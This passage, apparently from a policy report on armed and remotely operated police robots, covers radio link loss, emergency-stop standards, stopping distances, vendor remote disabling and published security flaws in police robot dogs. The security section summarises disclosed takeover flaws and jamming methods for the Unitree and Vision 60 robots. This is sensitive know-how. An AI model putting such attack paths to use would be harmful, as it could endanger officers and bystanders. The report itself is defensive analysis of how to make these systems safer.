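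Other transmitters add to the problem because many robots share their radio frequencies with Wi-Fi and other equipment, and some data is lost when devices transmit at the same time. The wildlife survey *Estimating the density of raccoon dogs (Nyctereutes procyonoides) and water deer* gives the range of its drone's controller as about 15 kilometres without interference, but usually 1.5 to 3 kilometres in cities with strong interference.

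A weak link often loses some data before it fails completely. Cauchi and colleagues drove around Modena sending video over 5G. Nearly all the data arrived on most of the route, but only about 90% arrived in some places among dense buildings and at complex junctions. A system can resend the missing data, which adds delay, or carry on without it, which damages the picture. The choice is more serious for commands. An order to fire that arrives late may be worse than one that never arrives, because the situation in which the operator gave it has passed. The next section covers what the robot should do when the link drops altogether.

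Each of the usual remedies has drawbacks. A relay, placed in a stairwell for example, receives the signal and passes it on. It adds some delay and another battery that can run out, and installing it may mean sending an officer into the building that the robot was supposed to enter alone. A cable, or tether, avoids the radio problem and is difficult to interfere with from a distance. But it limits how far the robot can go, it can catch on furniture or in a closing door, and the suspect can cut it. It would make little sense on a drone that has to fly quickly around corners.

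A cellular connection makes a good backup because it needs no equipment at the scene and covers most of a city. But it depends on a phone company's network, which may be busiest during a shooting, when hundreds of people are calling for help or looking for their children. Cauchi and colleagues recommend using two links. Their car sent the same video over 5G and over a short-range radio system with receivers along the road. The short-range system took 2 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 18 to 20 for 5G, but it stopped working where there were no receivers, while 5G still carried the video. Using both requires a second radio on the vehicle and a network of receivers that someone has to build and maintain.

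A school can install such equipment in advance. Community Impact's *Boerne ISD hosts drone demonstration to respond to campus intruders* (2026) reports that Mithril's founder compared the company's network to a sprinkler system that covers the whole campus, and said the link to Austin used neither the school's Wi-Fi nor the open web. If this is right, it answers part of DroneXL's objection. Police who send a robot into a stranger's house have no equipment installed there beforehand. The NYPD's policy mentions "alternative secure communication methods" for places where radio works badly, but does not name them.

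### At the scene or in another city

Distance alone adds little delay. Light in an optical fibre covers the roughly 1,000 miles between Austin and Deltona in about 8 milliseconds, although real connections take longer because they follow indirect routes and pass through network equipment. In *From Canada to Japan*, Capy, Kwok and colleagues (2025) had 24 people in Canada move a bottle using a robot arm in the same room and another robot some 10,000 kilometres away in Japan. Their reported workload did not differ significantly between the two. With the nearby robot, 96% finished the task, compared with 75% with the distant one, but the robots and bottles were also different, so distance may not explain the gap.

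Participants watched both robots on a screen, so this experiment measured the effect of adding kilometres to a remote link. It did not test the benefit of being at the scene, where an operator has information that does not pass through the link.

An operator near the robot can also get information from sound. In the blood-vessel study, two participants in the same room as the robot heard its motors and used the noise to judge when it was responding. A police operator outside a house may hear a shot, a scream or the robot falling down the stairs even if the video has frozen. The operator can also look at the building, notice a window that the robot's camera has not shown, and ask the officer who last saw the suspect or the relative who knows where the children sleep. New York's police keep their operators at the scene. But an operator there may be within range of the suspect's gun and may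 be working on a tablet in rain, noise and confusion.

An operator in another city relies on cameras, microphones and other people for information. The Washington Times describes a 12-person team in Austin that works from live video and audio, can order an attacker through a loudspeaker to drop the gun, and talks to school staff during the attack. But Government Technology reports that each team has 11 members, four of whom are pilots. The company told Magill (2025, *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools*) that it would be able to use a school's own cameras to check whether a threat was real before sending a drone.

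This team would know more in some respects than a lone officer at the front door, because it could watch several corridors at once. But it relies on people at the school to tell it what the cameras miss, and during an attack, a teacher behind a locked door may know only what is happening in one room. A pilot in Austin who wants to know whether the man with a gun is a plain-clothes officer has to find someone who knows, and that takes far longer than any delay in the video.

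### More time and more angles

Defenders of remote operation can reply that an operator who is in no danger has less need to hurry. An officer in a doorway may have to decide at once whether a suspect is reaching for a gun, while an officer operating a robot remotely can wait, move the robot and look again from another side. A later section considers whether distance also makes people more willing to use force.

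The argument is strong for a siege in which the suspect is alone. If the robot is the only thing the suspect can shoot, the police lose at most the robot by waiting, and a half-second delay hardly matters. A view from outside the robot can also make up for some of the delay. *A 3DGS-Driven Dynamic Viewpoint and Vibrotactile Framework for Subsea Teleoperation* (2026) compared views for steering an underwater vehicle. With a delay of 0.2 seconds or less, the choice of view made no significant difference to speed. At half a second, operators who had only the vehicle's own view had more collisions than those who saw it from outside. At one second, operators with the outside view finished fastest.

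The argument is much weaker when other people are in danger, because the operator's safety does not give a hostage or a student more time. Mithril's pilots would be safe in Austin but would still have to decide in seconds.

Each extra camera angle uses bandwidth and needs someone to watch it, and cameras that share one link can fail together. At Mithril, staff in an operations centre follow several feeds and relay what they learn to the pilots, according to The Texas Tribune. This spares the pilots from watching every feed, but spoken messages take time and can be wrong or misunderstood.

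More time and more angles also don't make up for a picture that is too poor. The students in Bindemann and colleagues' first experiment had three stills of each player and could look at them for as long as they liked, but did poorly.

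## Stopping the robot: emergency stops, lost signals and remote disabling

Engineers developed the emergency stop for factories. A worker who sees danger presses a button within reach, the power goes off, and the machine is usually harmless once it has stopped. None of this is certain with a police robot. The operator may be in another building, the stop command may depend on a radio link, and a robot that loses power can fall down a staircase or may still have a live weapon on board.

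### Buttons, wireless stops and timers

The simplest emergency stop is a physical button on the robot. The Husky A300, a wheeled robot, has two large red buttons, one at the front and one at the rear. Pressing either immediately cuts power to the wheels, according to MYBOTSHOP's *Robotic Manipulator Safety*. The buttons work without a radio link, but someone has to be within arm's reach to press them. Restarting is also risky, because the robot may start moving as soon as someone presses the restart button.

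A wireless stop lets the operator do the same from a distance, with a handheld transmitter or a tablet. A stop command can't reach the robot if the connection is lost, so the Husky's optional wireless stop also engages automatically when the robot loses contact with the transmitter.

A robot can use a timer to stop itself when it loses contact with its controller. The controller sends short messages at regular intervals, often called a heartbeat, and each message restarts a countdown. If the countdown reaches zero, the robot stops, whether the cause is a flat battery in the controller, a crashed program or a thick wall blocking the signal. Husarion's *EMU Configuration* describes a wheeled robot whose motors stop as soon as the regular messages do, and whose emergency stop then stays on until someone resets it.

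### What the machine-safety standards require

Two international standards set out how machines should stop. ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop itself, and IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment. Schneider Electric and other manufacturers use the standards' three stop categories:

- Category 0: the power to the motors goes off immediately, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
- Category 1: the machine brakes under power, and the power goes off once it has stopped.
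- Category 2: the machine brakes under power, and the power stays on.

An emergency stop must be triggered by a single human action. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that the standards treat it as a "complementary" measure because it doesn't keep people away from the danger. A vendor therefore can't offer a good emergency stop in place of a robot that behaves safely. Leuze, a maker of safety sensors, adds that the stop must cover the whole machine unless that would cause hazards. The control must be red on a yellow background, and people must be able to recognise it without thinking.

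These rules suit a tracked bomb-disposal robot, which stands still without power. They are harder to apply to machines that need power to stay upright or in the air. A category 2 stop is often best for such machines, according to the engineering guide *Stop Categories*, but both standards allow only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops. According to ISO's summary, ISO 13850 also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

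A category 1 stop is gentler than a category 0 stop. The robot arm described in Standard Bots' *Safety* slows down under control, then loses power while its brakes engage. But a controlled stop needs working motors and software, and faulty software may be the reason someone pressed the button. A category 0 stop avoids that problem by cutting the power at once, but it causes a fall.

### How Spot stops

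Boston Dynamics publishes unusually detailed documents about how its robot dog, Spot, stops. *E-Stop Service* describes a software stop that relies on a heartbeat, a regular check-in message from each device on a list. The robot sets a time limit between messages for each device. The motors can run only while every device has checked in on time and none is signaling a stop. Each message must also correctly answer a new challenge from the robot. A wrong answer does not reset the time limit, so a frozen program that repeats an old message cannot keep the motors running.

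A device can request one of two kinds of stop. The first cuts motor power immediately, while the second has the robot try to halt and sit down before the power is cut. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends the second where possible, because the robot drops if it suddenly loses power.

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) classifies the emergency stop on a Spot with an arm as category 0. The stop takes up to 200 milliseconds to respond. The joints then go loose and the arm collapses, which the company considers safer than letting the robot fall with stiff limbs. Operators should assume the robot needs at least 1.2 metres in front and behind, and 2 metres to each side, to complete the stop. The robot may tip over on stairs or a slope, or slide downhill.

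*Operational Safety*, a guide for Spot's users, allows operators to use the emergency stop only when they have a full view of the robot and its surroundings, but police usually send in a robot because nobody can safely have that view.

The protection also depends on settings. Spot's software allows a gap between check-ins of up to 65,530 seconds, or about 18 hours. At that setting, the battery would run out long before the timer, since Boston Dynamics' *Spot spec sheet* (2020) gives an average battery life of 90 minutes. This is the limit for developers, and there is no sign that any police department uses such a setting. Since version 3.3 of the software, Spot can also run without this stop service. A newer service, which Boston Dynamics' *Release Notes* call Keepalive, now manages what the robot does when it loses contact.

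Boston Dynamics also advises developers to send Spot movement commands that expire quickly and to keep renewing them, so that the robot halts if the controlling program fails. A hardware update added an emergency stop button, according to IMechE, the British engineers' institution. A department still needs to know which of these protections are active on its own robots, and a vendor's statement that the product "has an emergency stop" is not enough to establish this.

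### How far the robot travels first

A robot's stopping distance is how far it travels before braking starts plus how far it travels while braking. This equals *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the robot's speed, *t* is the time before braking starts and *a* is the rate at which it slows down.

Suppose a robot moves at 3.5 miles per hour, or 1.56 metres per second, and loses its signal just after receiving a message. With a half-second timer, it travels about 0.8 metres before it begins to brake. If it then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it travels another 0.6 metres before stopping.

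The table repeats the calculation for a PackBot, which the NYPD says can reach 5.8 miles an hour, and for a drone flying at 60 miles an hour, the speed reported for Mithril's school drones. The timer and braking rates are assumptions. The ground robots slow by 2 metres per second every second, and the drone by 10.

| Robot | Before braking | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot at 3.5 mph | 0.8 m | 0.6 m | 1.4 m |
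| PackBot at 5.8 mph | 1.3 m | 1.7 m | 3.0 m |
| Drone at 60 mph | 13.4 m | 36 m | 49 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, which is why the drone's total stopping distance is so large. In a school corridor, a drone at full speed would probably hit something before it could stop. For a slow ground robot, the surroundings can matter more than the calculated stopping distance. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, for another four-legged robot, tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground and possibly more on slopes or uneven floors.

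A shorter timer reduces the distance the robot travels after losing its signal, but causes more false stops. Suppose the controller sends ten messages a second and the link loses one in ten at random, about the share of data that Cauchi and colleagues lost in the worst parts of Modena. A half-second timer would run out after five losses in a row, about once every three hours. A fifth-of-a-second timer would run out after two, about every 11 seconds. A robot that stopped that often would be useless, and its operators would soon look for a way to turn the timer off.

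Real links tend to lose messages in bursts, for example when the robot goes behind a wall, so even the half-second timer would trip more often than this. A department can find out how often only by testing the robot in the kinds of building where it will work.

### Stopping the motors does not make the weapon safe

Many emergency stops act on the motors, but a weapon is a payload and can have its own power. Spot, for example, has separate safety interlocks (circuits that must stay complete for a part to receive power) for its motors and its payloads, according to Boston Dynamics' *Electrical Interface*. This separation makes sense for a camera, which is still useful after the robot stops walking. A weapon that kept its power in the same way could still fire after people believed they had stopped the robot. Boston Dynamics forbids weapons on Spot, so nobody should assume that its interlocks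 would make one safe.

Stopping a robot's motors can make a weapon mounted on it more dangerous. Spot's manual calls the robot's final position after a loss of power "entirely unpredictable", so the weapon may end up pointing at someone else when the robot collapses. The weapon therefore has to become safe before the legs give way, or at least at the same moment.

No stop mechanism can undo a shot or an explosion, or remove the energy of a moving drone. If a drone flying level at 60 miles an hour and two metres above the floor lost all power, it would travel about 17 metres before landing, ignoring air resistance. Nobody could steer it during those 0.6 seconds.

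Engineers usually separate the controls for driving the robot, arming the weapon (making it able to fire) and firing it. If one circuit and one program handle all three, a single fault or a wrong press on the tablet can fire the weapon. With separate circuits, a firing signal does nothing unless the weapon is also armed. If a false arming signal and a false firing signal each occur once in 1,000 deployments, and the faults are independent, both should occur together only once in a million deployments. But two circuits that share a processor or a damaged cable can fail together, and then most of the benefit disappears.

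Different people should also drive the robot and arm its weapon. In Dallas, Jeremy Borchardt both proposed the explosive and steered the robot that carried it. A design could let the operator drive while only a commander can arm the weapon. Spot's stop software already has a suitable rule for its motors. Every device on a list must allow the motors to run, and any one can stop them. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* explains that the list may contain only the tablet, or may require a second program as well. For a weapon, the same rule would require two people to agree before it could fire, and either could prevent it.

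A commander can give or refuse permission to arm while the drone is on its way, so requiring agreement need not delay its arrival, which Mithril wants within 15 seconds when there is a gunman. The pilot still makes the last decision.

### What the robot should do when the signal is lost

If a stop command travels over the same radio link as the driving commands, losing that link disables both. The spec sheet for Spot describes its emergency stop as "enabled through controller", so pressing the button has no effect once the operator has lost the link. The robot therefore has to enter a safe state, in which it does no further harm, on its own when it loses the signal. A second radio for the stop command also helps, but a basement or interference may block both radios.

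The timer can miss a loss of control. A check-in uses far less data than video, so it may get through a weak link after the picture has frozen. The robot would then carry on normally although its operator had no live video. The tablet can also keep checking in when nobody is watching it. A better design would have the tablet stop checking in when fresh video stops arriving, and require the operator to keep a hand on a control.

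A safe state is hard to define for a moving robot. Halting is often safest, but a robot that halts in a doorway may block a hostage's only way out. The NYPD's policy lists signal loss among the things that can make its robots fall. A drone has more options, but hovering uses up the battery, landing may put the drone in the suspect's hands, and flying back means moving through a building without a pilot.

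With the option described in Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service*, a Spot robot that loses contact walks back the way it came, up to a set distance, instead of halting. If it has not regained contact by the end, its normal signal-loss response begins. This is sensible in a building where the radio worked a few metres back. However, the company warns that the robot may move by itself for unexpected distances. During a siege, officers or a fleeing child may have entered the corridor behind it.

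Some functions are designed to continue when the signal is lost. According to Boston Dynamics' *Autowalk Service*, a recorded mission runs on the robot and needs no further contact after it starts. This is useful for inspecting a factory at night, but on a robot that could use force, it would remove the protection the timer is supposed to provide.

Deciding what the weapon should do is easier, because it should disarm whenever the link fails. A robot with no link can't receive an order to fire, so even if a gunman is about to kill a hostage, leaving it armed helps only if software is allowed to choose the target. Otherwise, police lose only the time needed to rearm it when the link returns. A suspect who knew that the weapon disarms when the link fails could try to jam the radio, which the next section discusses, but police would still have the options they had before they sent the robot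 in.

Movement and weapons therefore need different responses to a lost signal. A robot may reasonably keep its balance, or even walk back, while its weapon is disabled. This requires separate circuits for movement and the weapon.

### Operator, commander or bystander

The operator can react fastest and usually knows best what the robot is doing, but the emergency may be the operator's own mistake. UW Robot Learning (2023), a university laboratory that works with Spot, requires at least two people for outdoor tests and requires that the emergency stop stay on the tablet even when other software is driving the robot. A police department could adopt the two-person rule cheaply by giving a second officer a stop control and no other task.

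A commander's switch provides an independent check only if the commander is watching, and it adds another link that can fail. If the robot requires regular messages from two controllers, and each link works 99% of the time independently of the other, both work only about 98% of the time. The robot then stops without good reason about twice as often as it would with one link. These extra stops may be acceptable when the robot is searching an empty house, but they are more serious when someone inside is bleeding.

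Factories put stop buttons where anyone in danger can reach them. Around a police robot, the person in danger may be a hostage, an officer or the suspect. The NYPD has good reasons for its policy that only trained operators should touch its robots or power them off. A suspect could press an easily reached stop button to disable the robot. Boston Dynamics' *Safe Handling for Spot* also warns that a person who grabs a moving Spot risks injury, because the robot may flail its legs to keep its balance.

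This leaves anyone the robot pins or strikes by mistake with no way to stop it. A public stop button seems worth having on a robot that carries only a camera, since a suspect who presses it gains little. On an armed robot, the button could save a hostage, but a gunman could also use it to protect himself from the police. A stop that officers can operate at close range, with a key or a coded transmitter, solves only part of this problem, because a hostage alone in a room with the robot couldn't use it.

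### Should the vendor be able to switch it off?

Under the December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, the customer's software licence ends automatically if the customer intentionally uses Spot as a weapon or to harm or intimidate a person. The company may then disable some or all of the robot's functions, which CJTTEC describes as a right to shut the robot down remotely. The company's *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* also forbids such uses and provides for ten days' written notice for remedies such as cancelling the lease.

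The Policing Project, which has drafted a framework for regulating police robots, wants to require vendors to have the means to disable or take back robots, or particular features, when an agency breaks the law or the terms of service.

There is a reasonable case for letting manufacturers remotely disable robots that police have armed. A city council may not learn what its police have mounted on a robot until after they have used it, and a lawsuit can take years. The threat of losing a $100,000 machine might deter a department from arming it. After a sale, remote disabling would also help the company uphold its promise not to arm police.

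Remote disabling by the vendor would rarely stop an attack in progress. The vendor would first have to learn about the attack. Dallas police improvised their bomb within a few hours, and the vendor would probably have learned of it only from the news. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* says that the robot sends performance data whenever it is online, unless the customer turns this off, but that data would not necessarily reveal a weapon. The order to disable the robot would then have to reach it, and the NYPD runs its robots' software on a closed network.

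Letting a licence expire is slower still, but it can work without a live connection. In 2020 the company said it could refuse to renew a misused robot's licence, which would eventually deactivate the robot, according to an Associated Press story carried by NDTV. Spot can also fetch licence updates automatically from a company server, according to Sphere Drones' *Boston Dynamics Spot Software Release Version 3.1*.

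A remote kill switch is more dangerous the faster it works and the more robots it can reach. An attacker who gained control of a vendor's disabling system might be able to stop every connected robot of that model at once, whereas an attack on one department's tablet affects one robot. A clerical mistake about a licence could have the same effect. If the order to stop arrived during a rescue, the robot might collapse on the stairs in front of the people it was leading out.

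The vendor would also have to judge what counts as misuse. In Hyannis, police used Spot to corner a man who had taken his mother hostage. A ban on using the robot to "intimidate any person" could cover that if read literally. A private company would then decide whether a police operation was legitimate, and it would have a commercial reason to be lenient with a good customer.

Remote disabling is therefore better used as a slow penalty than as an emergency stop. A safer version would give the department notice and take effect only when the robot was next switched on, so it would not interrupt an operation under way. It could disable a weapon feature but leave the camera working. A court or a public oversight body, rather than the vendor alone, could decide when to use it. Delayed disabling would not prevent the first misuse. A faster switch probably wouldn't either, and it would put every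 legitimate operation at risk.

A police department has its own reason to want a remote switch, because someone may steal a robot or drag it out of radio range. Here too, disabling the weapon matters more than stopping the motors, and the weapon should already have disarmed itself when the robot lost the signal.

Mithril's own pilots fly its drones, so the company controls both the weapon and the means of stopping it. People at the school and the police on their way there have no switch. If a pilot in Austin mistakes a plain-clothes officer for the attacker, someone in the building needs a way to ground the drone without first contacting the company.

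## Takeover and jamming: how secure police robots are

An outsider can interfere with a police robot in five main ways, and each needs a different protection. For example, a robot that its vendor calls "encrypted" may encrypt its video but still accept commands from outsiders.

| What the attacker does | Main protection | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the radio link | Radios that keep changing frequency, a second link or a cable | A jammer that is strong or close enough |
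| Watches the video | Encryption, which scrambles data for anyone without the key | Commands from strangers; viewing by anyone who has the key, perhaps including the maker |
| Sends commands | Authentication, which checks that an authorised controller sent each command | A stolen tablet, or one key shared by every robot of that model |
| Changes the software | Signed updates, which carry a code proving that they come from the maker | Mistakes in the maker's own software |
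| Uses the maker's remote access | Network separation, which keeps the robot off the internet | Attackers within radio range |

### What the protections can and cannot do

Jamming drowns out the operator's signal with noise. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because jamming works without reading or imitating the signal. A suspect with a jammer also has an advantage if they are closer to the robot than the operator is. In open space, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so if a jammer is 5 metres from the robot and an equally powerful controller is 100 metres away, the jammer's signal arrives 400 times stronger. Good radios can overcome some of that difference, but none are immune to jamming, so a robot also needs a safe response to losing its signal.

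Sabouri (2026) warns in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* that a communication delay of only 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss its footing on stairs. Such a delay should matter much less for a robot that keeps its own balance, as Spot does.

Encryption and authentication are easy to confuse because vendors often provide them together. Encryption keeps a message private, and authentication establishes who sent it. A robot also has to reject old messages, as Spot's stop service does. Otherwise, an attacker could record a genuine command and send it again.

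Keeping the robot off the internet prevents the vendor from accessing it remotely or switching it off. But it also prevents automatic security updates, so someone in the department has to install them by hand.

An attacker can also deceive a robot without breaking into it, for example by feeding its sensors false information about its location. Sabouri grades defences on a nine-step scale of technical readiness. Protections for the communication link score 7 to 9, so they already work in the field. Defences against deceiving the sensors or the operator mostly score 3 to 5 and are still largely experimental. The evidence behind these grades is thin because only 15 of the roughly 130 sources in the survey include tests on four-legged robots. Most of the rest concern cars, drones and factory machines.

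### What researchers have done to commercial robots

In 2017 the security firm IOActive found nearly 50 flaws, including unencrypted communications and unsigned updates, in more than a dozen robots, according to its *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026). Since 2025, researchers have found similar flaws in robots sold to police.

Many of the findings concern Unitree, a Chinese company that makes cheap four-legged and humanoid robots. In March 2025, *CVE-2025-2894*, a notice from the security research group AHA!, disclosed a hidden remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. The service gave Unitree, and anyone else with the right key, complete control of the robot. They could also see through its cameras, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. One known key no longer works. Encrypting the link between the operator and the robot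 would not have prevented this access, because the service was a separate way in.

On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who had also investigated the Go1, published a flaw called UniPwn. It affected Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control, and the researchers said that an infected robot could then infect others nearby. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that the robots encrypted the relevant messages, but the keys were built into the software and Makris had published them in July.

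Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they went public, it said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

That same month, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), a study from the robot-security company Alias Robotics, reported that the G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without the operator's knowledge. Unitree told The Wire China that it does not obtain private or sensitive data without the user's authorisation. Yet *Cybersecurity AI* also called the G1's security the most mature its researchers had seen in a commercial robot. A longer study, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), gave it a B+. Its researchers broke one of two layers of encryption, but the other withstood more than 500 attempts.

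The G1 had strong encryption around its internal workings, but its Bluetooth setup gave strangers access. An overall security grade can mislead a police buyer, because an attacker needs only one weak point.

Unitree responded better in 2026. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, found a new way to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid, from Bluetooth range. The robot's key was protected, but Unitree's cloud service did not check whether the person asking for it owned the robot. The company corrected this in July, before Laflamme published the research on 27 August. Laflamme received $6,700 in rewards for the work. When The Hacker News published *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), it could not confirm that new robot software fixed the remaining flaws. Unitree released an update on 1 September that does fix them, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s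 *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), though Laflamme has not checked it.

The most serious findings for police concern the Vision 60, a robot dog from Ghost Robotics. In October 2025 Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*. The robot's command link had neither encryption nor authentication, so an attacker could impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control. The robot accepts connections over Wi-Fi and the mobile phone network.

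A second advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), followed in July. One flaw let an outsider on the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its video, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. Another let an attacker disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. A third let an intruder join the operator's session unnoticed and partly interact with the robot. The operator would still be connected, so investigators might later attribute the intruder's actions to that officer.

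Neither advisory reported a fix. They cover different pieces of software, so it is unclear whether Ghost Robotics has since fixed the flaws from 2025.

Robot makers are often slow to fix security flaws. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of published flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 127 of the 255 records about robots (about 50%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of records about AI software. The true share for robots could be higher, because some makers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. An attacker could exploit 167 of the robot flaws over a network without logging in or needing the owner to do anything.

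Some manufacturers respond better to security flaws. The Danish company Universal Robots patched a critical flaw in its factory robots, and both the company and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published advisories, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*.

### Police forces with affected robots

The police in Topeka, Kansas, bought a Unitree Go2 Pro for $5,360 in the summer of 2025, KSNT reports, about a fiftieth of the price of the Spot in Los Angeles. They later bought two more Unitree robot dogs. They send the dogs in ahead of officers when, for example, a suspect has barricaded himself. A police spokesman told The Wire China that other companies had a much better product that the department could not afford.

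UniPwn affected the Go2 line and was still present in Unitree's software that September, so Topeka's first robot was probably vulnerable when it arrived. Researchers have found more flaws in the line since. NIST's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, describes a flaw in some Go2 models that lets an outsider run a program that has full control and survives a restart. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* covers another flaw and lists the Go2 Pro. Whether Topeka has installed any fixes is not public.

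Police in Pullman, Washington, and Port St. Lucie, Florida, have also bought Unitree robot dogs. Police Magazine describes Pullman's, called MIKE, as equipped for crisis negotiation. The reports do not specify the models, so it is unclear whether these robots have the same flaws.

In Britain, Nottinghamshire Police tested a robot dog for sieges and hostage situations. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the robot was a Unitree Go2 vulnerable to UniPwn and that the force had ignored his attempts to warn them. Biometric Update's *UK police force to test robot dog equipped with AI analytics* credits the design to Nathan Wallace. Both accounts may be right if Wallace added equipment to a Unitree robot, but only the researchers have identified the maker. In the BBC's *Police test robot dog for potential UK rollout*, a chief inspector said there were "absolutely no plans" to fit weapons.

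Ghost Robotics markets the Vision 60 to police for crowd monitoring and reconnaissance. In *Robotics for Safer Communities*, the company says that leading law enforcement agencies trust the robot, but does not name them.

None of these disclosures concerns Spot or the older tracked robots, including the model that Dallas armed. Sabouri reports that each Spot has its own cryptographic keys, which should prevent one compromised robot from exposing all the others. However, researchers have less opportunity to test Spot, which costs $100,000. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. Spot may have few published flaws because it is safer or because fewer people have tested it.

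Even an unarmed robot can do some harm if a stranger takes it over. Sabouri calculates that a 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres a second has 225 joules of energy, about as much as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. Spot, which is lighter and slower, has about 41 joules at 3.5 miles an hour.

### No known takeover during a police operation

There is no known confirmed case of anyone taking over a police ground robot during an operation. INCIBE's entries for the Vision 60 flaws also record no exploitation. Researchers carried out all the demonstrations described above.

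The lack of reported takeovers is weaker evidence than the lack of reports of a second killing by an American police robot, because a takeover can look like a fault. An operator whose robot freezes in a stairwell will assume the walls are blocking the signal, but jamming would look the same. An intruder who only watched the robot's video feed might leave no sign. Detecting these attacks would require the robot to keep good records and someone to examine them, and police have little reason to publicise what they find.

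The number of operations is also small. If 60 teams, roughly the number that Kelly reported using Spot, each sent in a robot five times a year, there would be 300 operations a year. If experts examined all of them and found no takeovers, the usual statistical test could rule out only a rate above about 1 in 100. If only one in ten takeovers were detected, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 10. The real rate is probably far lower, because few suspects have the skill or the time. But the absence of known takeovers cannot establish that, and past suspects had little reason to attack a robot that carried only a camera.

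### Has AI made flaws cheaper to find?

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, March 2026), another paper from Alias Robotics, reports tests of an AI agent on a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton that helps people walk, and a window-cleaning robot. The team gave the agent each product's name but no technical documents. With people guiding it and stepping in for safety, it found 38 flaws, 30 of them critical or high in severity. Using credentials from one lawnmower, the team could have sent commands to 267 others. Someone within about 70 metres of the window cleaner could have switched off the suction that holds it to the glass.

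Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that finding these flaws would previously have taken months, but they estimate that the agent worked only three to five times faster than experts. They did not measure the times under controlled conditions. A separate human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. Many of the flaws were elementary, such as missing passwords. Alias Robotics sells robot security, and so does IOActive, which contributed to the work.

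The experiment is better evidence that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs. The need for specialist knowledge of robot software once kept most people from attacking robots, and the agent supplied much of that knowledge. The experiment did not test a police robot, but the Vision 60's missing authentication is the same kind of mistake.

Newer models can also find subtler errors. In December 2026, Anthropic showed that its Claude models could find 11 of 21 previously known bugs without hints, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. They also found more than a hundred new flaws in one part of Linux, the lawnmower's operating system. Makers can use the same tools to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. But this helps only if the maker acts on what is found, and the exoskeleton's manufacturer told the researchers that it was not accepting reports of security flaws.

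### A short job inside a cordon

Police can reply that this has little to do with how they use robots. A bomb squad's robot comes out of a van, works for an hour over a short radio link and goes back. An attacker would have to know the model, bring the right equipment and get close, without knowing in advance where the robot would be. Most people in a standoff, such as a man in a psychotic episode, could not do this.

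The reply is convincing for most calls, especially when the robot carries only a camera, but it is weaker against someone who has planned ahead. Radio waves pass through a police cordon. The Independent's *Meet revolutionary police robo-dog with weapon-detecting AI camera hitting UK streets* says that an operator can control Nottinghamshire's robot from up to a kilometre away, so an attacker might also be able to reach it from well outside the cordon. A robot with a mobile phone connection, like the Vision 60, may be reachable from much further away. The suspect is inside the cordon and often closer to the robot than its operator is.

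An attacker could also alter the robot's software weeks before an operation, while the robot was in storage, at a repair shop or on show at a school. The Go2 flaw in NIST's database would let such a change survive a restart. Makris warned that an attacker using UniPwn could also block new software from installing, so the department could not repair the robot in the usual way. A cordon does not protect against earlier tampering, so the department would have to check the software before each deployment, ideally against a signed copy from the maker, and keep the robot locked up between deployments.

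The reply doesn't apply to Mithril's school drones, which sit in known corridors for months, near hundreds of people, and wait for commands from another city. The company describes a separate network, which makes an attack from the internet less likely but does not rule out jamming inside the building, an attack on the control centre in Austin or tampering with a drone in its box.

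## Who decides to fire, and how distance affects the decision

Even when a robot is secure and has a good radio link, someone must decide whether to use force. That decision involves three jobs. An operator steers the robot, an observer watches the video and works out who is on the screen, and a commander gives permission. An officer with a pistol may have to do the equivalent of all three alone, but sees the situation first-hand. With a robot, a department can give the jobs to three people in three places.

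### How the decision gets split

Suppose a man has shot at police from a house where his brother is also trapped. The observer sees a figure in the back bedroom and reports "a man with a possible rifle". The commander, listening by radio, takes this to mean that the gunman is there and authorises force against him. A minute later the operator sees a man at the bedroom door and fires at him, but the man is the brother, who is holding a crutch.

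The observer, the commander and the operator each did roughly what the job required, but the word "possible" was lost as they relayed the information. The observer never recommended shooting, the commander never saw the picture, and the operator assumed someone else had identified the target.

Observers are also prone to bias. In five studies, Danielson and colleagues (2024) tested whether military strikes hit civilians partly because people tend to assume that unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies. An observer at a police siege who knows that a house contains a gunman may make a similar assumption about anyone who appears on the screen, although a siege is not a combat zone.

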